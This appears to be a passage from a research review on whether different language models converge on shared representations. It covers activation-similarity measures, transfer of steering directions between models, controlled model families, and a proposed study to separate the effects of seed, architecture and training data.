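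Mukherjee and colleagues ran these comparisons with models trained on the same English documents and with models trained on entirely separate ones. Separating the documents did not consistently make the models more or less alike. Shared training documents therefore do not seem to be the main source of agreement here, but the separate documents came from the same collection and had similar topics and style. The models were also very small and were trained on at most about 100 million tokens.

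Large models cannot be completely independent of one another. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) argues for convergence but acknowledges that separating the effects of shared training data from those of shared structure in the world remains an open question.

There is little evidence on how learning from other models' outputs affects this. The "DeepSeek" model in Choe and colleagues' comparison is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on outputs from its larger R1 model. Like Qwen, it recalled facts with attention in early layers. Its starting weights may therefore have mattered more than R1's outputs, but the study did not test R1. This model and Qwen are also not two independent cases, since one was built from the other.

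Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared the encoder of FLAN-T5, which reads text in both directions, with three models that predict the next token (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B). Middle-layer CKA was 0.16 to 0.42 among the three next-token models and at most 0.11 between them and FLAN-T5. This gap did not appear when similarity was measured by shared neighbours, so the effect of the training objective, or of the architecture that goes with it, may depend on the measure.

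Similarity scores can also be high for models that have not been trained. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, the average CKA was 0.86 for untrained models and 0.61 for trained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit found an even larger reversal for Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, about 0.81 untrained and 0.01 trained, and attributes it to a few very large activation values. Shared-neighbour scores in that study were higher for trained models, as expected, but in *Convergence Without Understanding* they were higher for untrained models, as CKA was. A comparison of activation graphs therefore needs untrained versions of the same models as a control, as well as shuffled items.

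The wording of prompts causes a similar problem for elicited graphs. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on passages that contradicted what they had learned. Rephrasing the question alone changed how often a model gave its memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. If one wording pushes every model towards the same kind of answer, the models will appear to agree more than they do.

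### Carrying a direction from one model into another

Causal tests come closer to showing that two models use a representation in the same way. Researchers take a direction that changes the first model's behaviour, translate it into the second model's coordinates and see whether it has the same effect there. Two studies used fairly simple maps for the translation. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took directions that change the language of a response and transferred them between a small and a larger Gemma 2 model. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used directions from small models to steer large ones.

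Cárdenas Piepereit's study, first posted in August 2026, trained a small network to translate one model's middle-layer activation for a question into the activation of another developer's model for the same question. Among 20 test questions, the translated activation was closest to the correct one 45% to 50% of the time for the three pairs of next-token models, compared with 5% by chance. For Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, the translation did no better than chance.

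The translated activations then replaced the target model's own while the model wrote a short text. The translation counted as a success if the text's representation was closest to the original question.

| Source and target | Right question inserted | Wrong question inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |

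Only one of the three pairs succeeded, in 7 of 30 trials (corrected p = 0.047). The evidence is probably weaker than that value suggests, because the test treated the 30 trials as independent when they were three attempts at each of ten questions. The text was also usually related to the question only in theme. For example, after receiving the activation for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that an activation pattern can be transferred without its meaning. The failures with Mistral may reflect incompatible representations, but its size, its compressed weights or the choice of layer could also explain them.

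*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, from November 2026, provides much stronger evidence. For each word t, it finds the direction in a chosen layer that most increases a model's tendency to output that word, either immediately or later:

v(t) = Jᵀu(t)

Here u(t) is the vector the model uses at the end to score the word, and J describes how small changes in the chosen layer affect the final layer on average. For each of 56 ordered pairs drawn from 17 language models in five families, the study fitted a single rotation between the two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others.

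Pushing a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". The researchers therefore measured the side effects on about 2,500 other words. In middle layers, a direction carried over from another model had side effects similar to those of the receiving model's own direction, with a rank correlation of 0.78. An unrestricted linear map reached 0.85, and a rotation fitted on shuffled words failed.

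Those side effects resemble the unlabelled edges of a neighbour graph. Both interventions behind the 0.78 figure took place in the same receiving model, so it does not measure how closely two models agree on the side effects. When each model received its own direction for a word, the side effects in the two models correlated at about 0.45. So directions translate well between the models, even though the models' reactions are only moderately similar.

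The study also tested two of the rival explanations. After it removed what simple co-occurrence statistics and standard word vectors could predict, the similarity between the language models' directions fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. It then transferred directions between 23 language models and 19 image classifiers that had never received text. All 437 pairs showed some transfer both ways. In the image classifiers, a direction from a language model raised the odds of the intended class about twentyfold, which is hard to explain by overlapping documents.

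However, the transferred direction had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction, and two-thirds of the increase was shared with closely related classes. The classifiers also relied on human concepts, since people chose the thousand categories they learned. Vision models trained without such categories resembled language models in their activations but not in how those activations affect the output. A model's representation therefore seems to depend on its training objective as well as on the world.

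Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, distinguish between reading a concept from a model and using it to change the model's behaviour. They fitted linear maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on neutral sentences. For truthfulness and sentiment, a classifier transferred from one model to another kept 81% to 91% of its performance above chance. A transferred steering direction kept 44% to 93% of its effect, and did worse than the classifier in 11 of 12 cases.

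Nine of those cases were inconclusive by the rules that Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance, and some of the loss may come from the maps. Still, the tendency is a reason for caution when comparing activation graphs. Most of these graphs record what a researcher can read from the activations, so they may overstate how similarly the models use those activations.

All of these tests transferred single concepts, broad attributes or whole questions between models. None transferred an edge, such as (Dante, birthplace, Florence), and checked whether it had the same effect in the second model.

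### Models that differ in only one respect

To separate the explanations, we need models that differ in one known way, and several suitable sets exist. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten training runs for each of several model sizes, using the same text but different seeds. Michaelov and colleagues released their three designs, called Parc, with six seeds each, and for a given seed they trained all three on the same text in the same order. *DataDecide* (2025) covers 25 training corpora.

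Most of these models are small. The best pair at a realistic size is Olmo 3 7B and the model from *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), which replaces three-quarters of the attention layers with recurrent ones.

| Set | What differs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| *PolyPythias* | Seed | At most 410 million weights |
| Parc | Architecture, with six seeds each | At most 169 million weights and about 2 billion training tokens |
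| Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid | Architecture, almost alone | One main run of each, with small differences in settings |
| *DataDecide* | Training text | At most 1 billion weights, and some corpora overlap |

In the Olmo pair, the hybrid matched the other model's score on the MMLU benchmark with 49% fewer tokens, so after equal training it probably knows more. Comparing the other model with an earlier hybrid checkpoint of equal accuracy would show whether the two know different things or just different amounts. The models' later training stages also used slightly different data and settings, so the comparison should use the versions from the end of the main training stage.

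*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) has already combined two such sets, studying social bias in ten PolyPythias models and 25 DataDecide models to examine the effects of both seeds and data. But the two sets differ in size and design, so variation between Pythia seeds is not a proper baseline for DataDecide. Variation between DataDecide's own three seeds is a better one.

### A study that could separate the explanations

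Nobody has run the following study. It is a proposed design, and the numbers in it are only suggestions.

1. **Choose the models.** Use PolyPythias for seeds, Parc and the Olmo pair for architecture, and DataDecide for training text. Add untrained copies as a control. PolyPythias and Parc learned from collections that date from 2020 or earlier, before chatbots were common, so training on chatbot outputs cannot explain any agreement among them.

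2. **Fix a list of facts.** Take 10,000 facts about 2,000 entities, in equal groups from very common to very rare. The training text is public, so researchers can count how often each subject and object occur together. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) already groups words by frequency when it compares Pythia runs. The list should include some falsehoods that are common in one corpus and rare in another. If overlapping text drives agreement, models should repeat the falsehoods in their own corpus.

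3. **Build the elicited graphs.** Ask for every fact in five wordings and repeat each question three times with different solved examples in the prompt. The smallest models cannot follow instructions to list triples, so they should complete sentences instead. The two Olmo models can also run open crawls, at least three each. Two different methods should match the entities, with people checking a sample, to show how much agreement the matching model creates.

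4. **Vary the language where possible.** The public sets consist mostly of English models. Bilingual models like those of Mukherjee and colleagues could answer the same questions in both of their languages.

5. **Build the activation graphs.** Give every model the same sentences about the same entities and link each entity to its ten nearest neighbours. Repeat this with a second set of sentences to obtain a retest ceiling. Graphs of sparse-autoencoder features can follow for a few models, with two autoencoders per model.

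6. **Divide the variation.** Record the probability that each model gives to each correct answer, and subtract the overall averages for models, prompts and languages. What remains describes which facts a model gets right, as opposed to how many:

   total = fact + fact × model + fact × prompt + fact × language + rerun and remainder

The "fact" term covers facts that are easy or hard for every model, and "fact × model" covers facts that only some models know. If "fact × model" made up 10% of the variation and "fact × prompt" 25%, rewording the question would change the graph more than switching models. Researchers could use the Parc models to split the 10% between architecture and seed.

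7. **Test the inference itself.** For every pair of models in a set, calculate how far their elicited graphs agree and how far their activation graphs agree, both relative to chance and to the retest ceiling. Then check whether pairs that agree more on one also agree more on the other. Pairs that have a model in common are not independent, so the significance test should shuffle whole models.

8. **Check a sample of edges causally.** Choose 100 edges that appear in both models' elicited and activation graphs, and 100 that appear only in both elicited graphs. For (Dante, birthplace, Florence), find the change in the first model's activations that turns its answer into Paris, and carry it into the second model with a map fitted on unrelated words. Compare the result with the second model's own version of the change, a shuffled map and a change for another relation.

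The causal check would also distinguish the two models in the top row of the table about Dante. After the change from Florence to Paris, a model that infers the country of birth should answer France, while one that recalls it directly should still answer Italy.

This design can distinguish the effects of seed, architecture, corpus and method, but it cannot fully separate the effect of a shared world from that of shared text, because people wrote all the corpora about the same world. To separate them, researchers could train new models on documents about invented worlds. Two sets of documents would describe the same invented world but have no sentences in common, and a third set, in the same style, would describe a different one. If models trained on the first two sets agreed with each other much more than with models trained on the third, they would have learned the same world without reading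 the same text.
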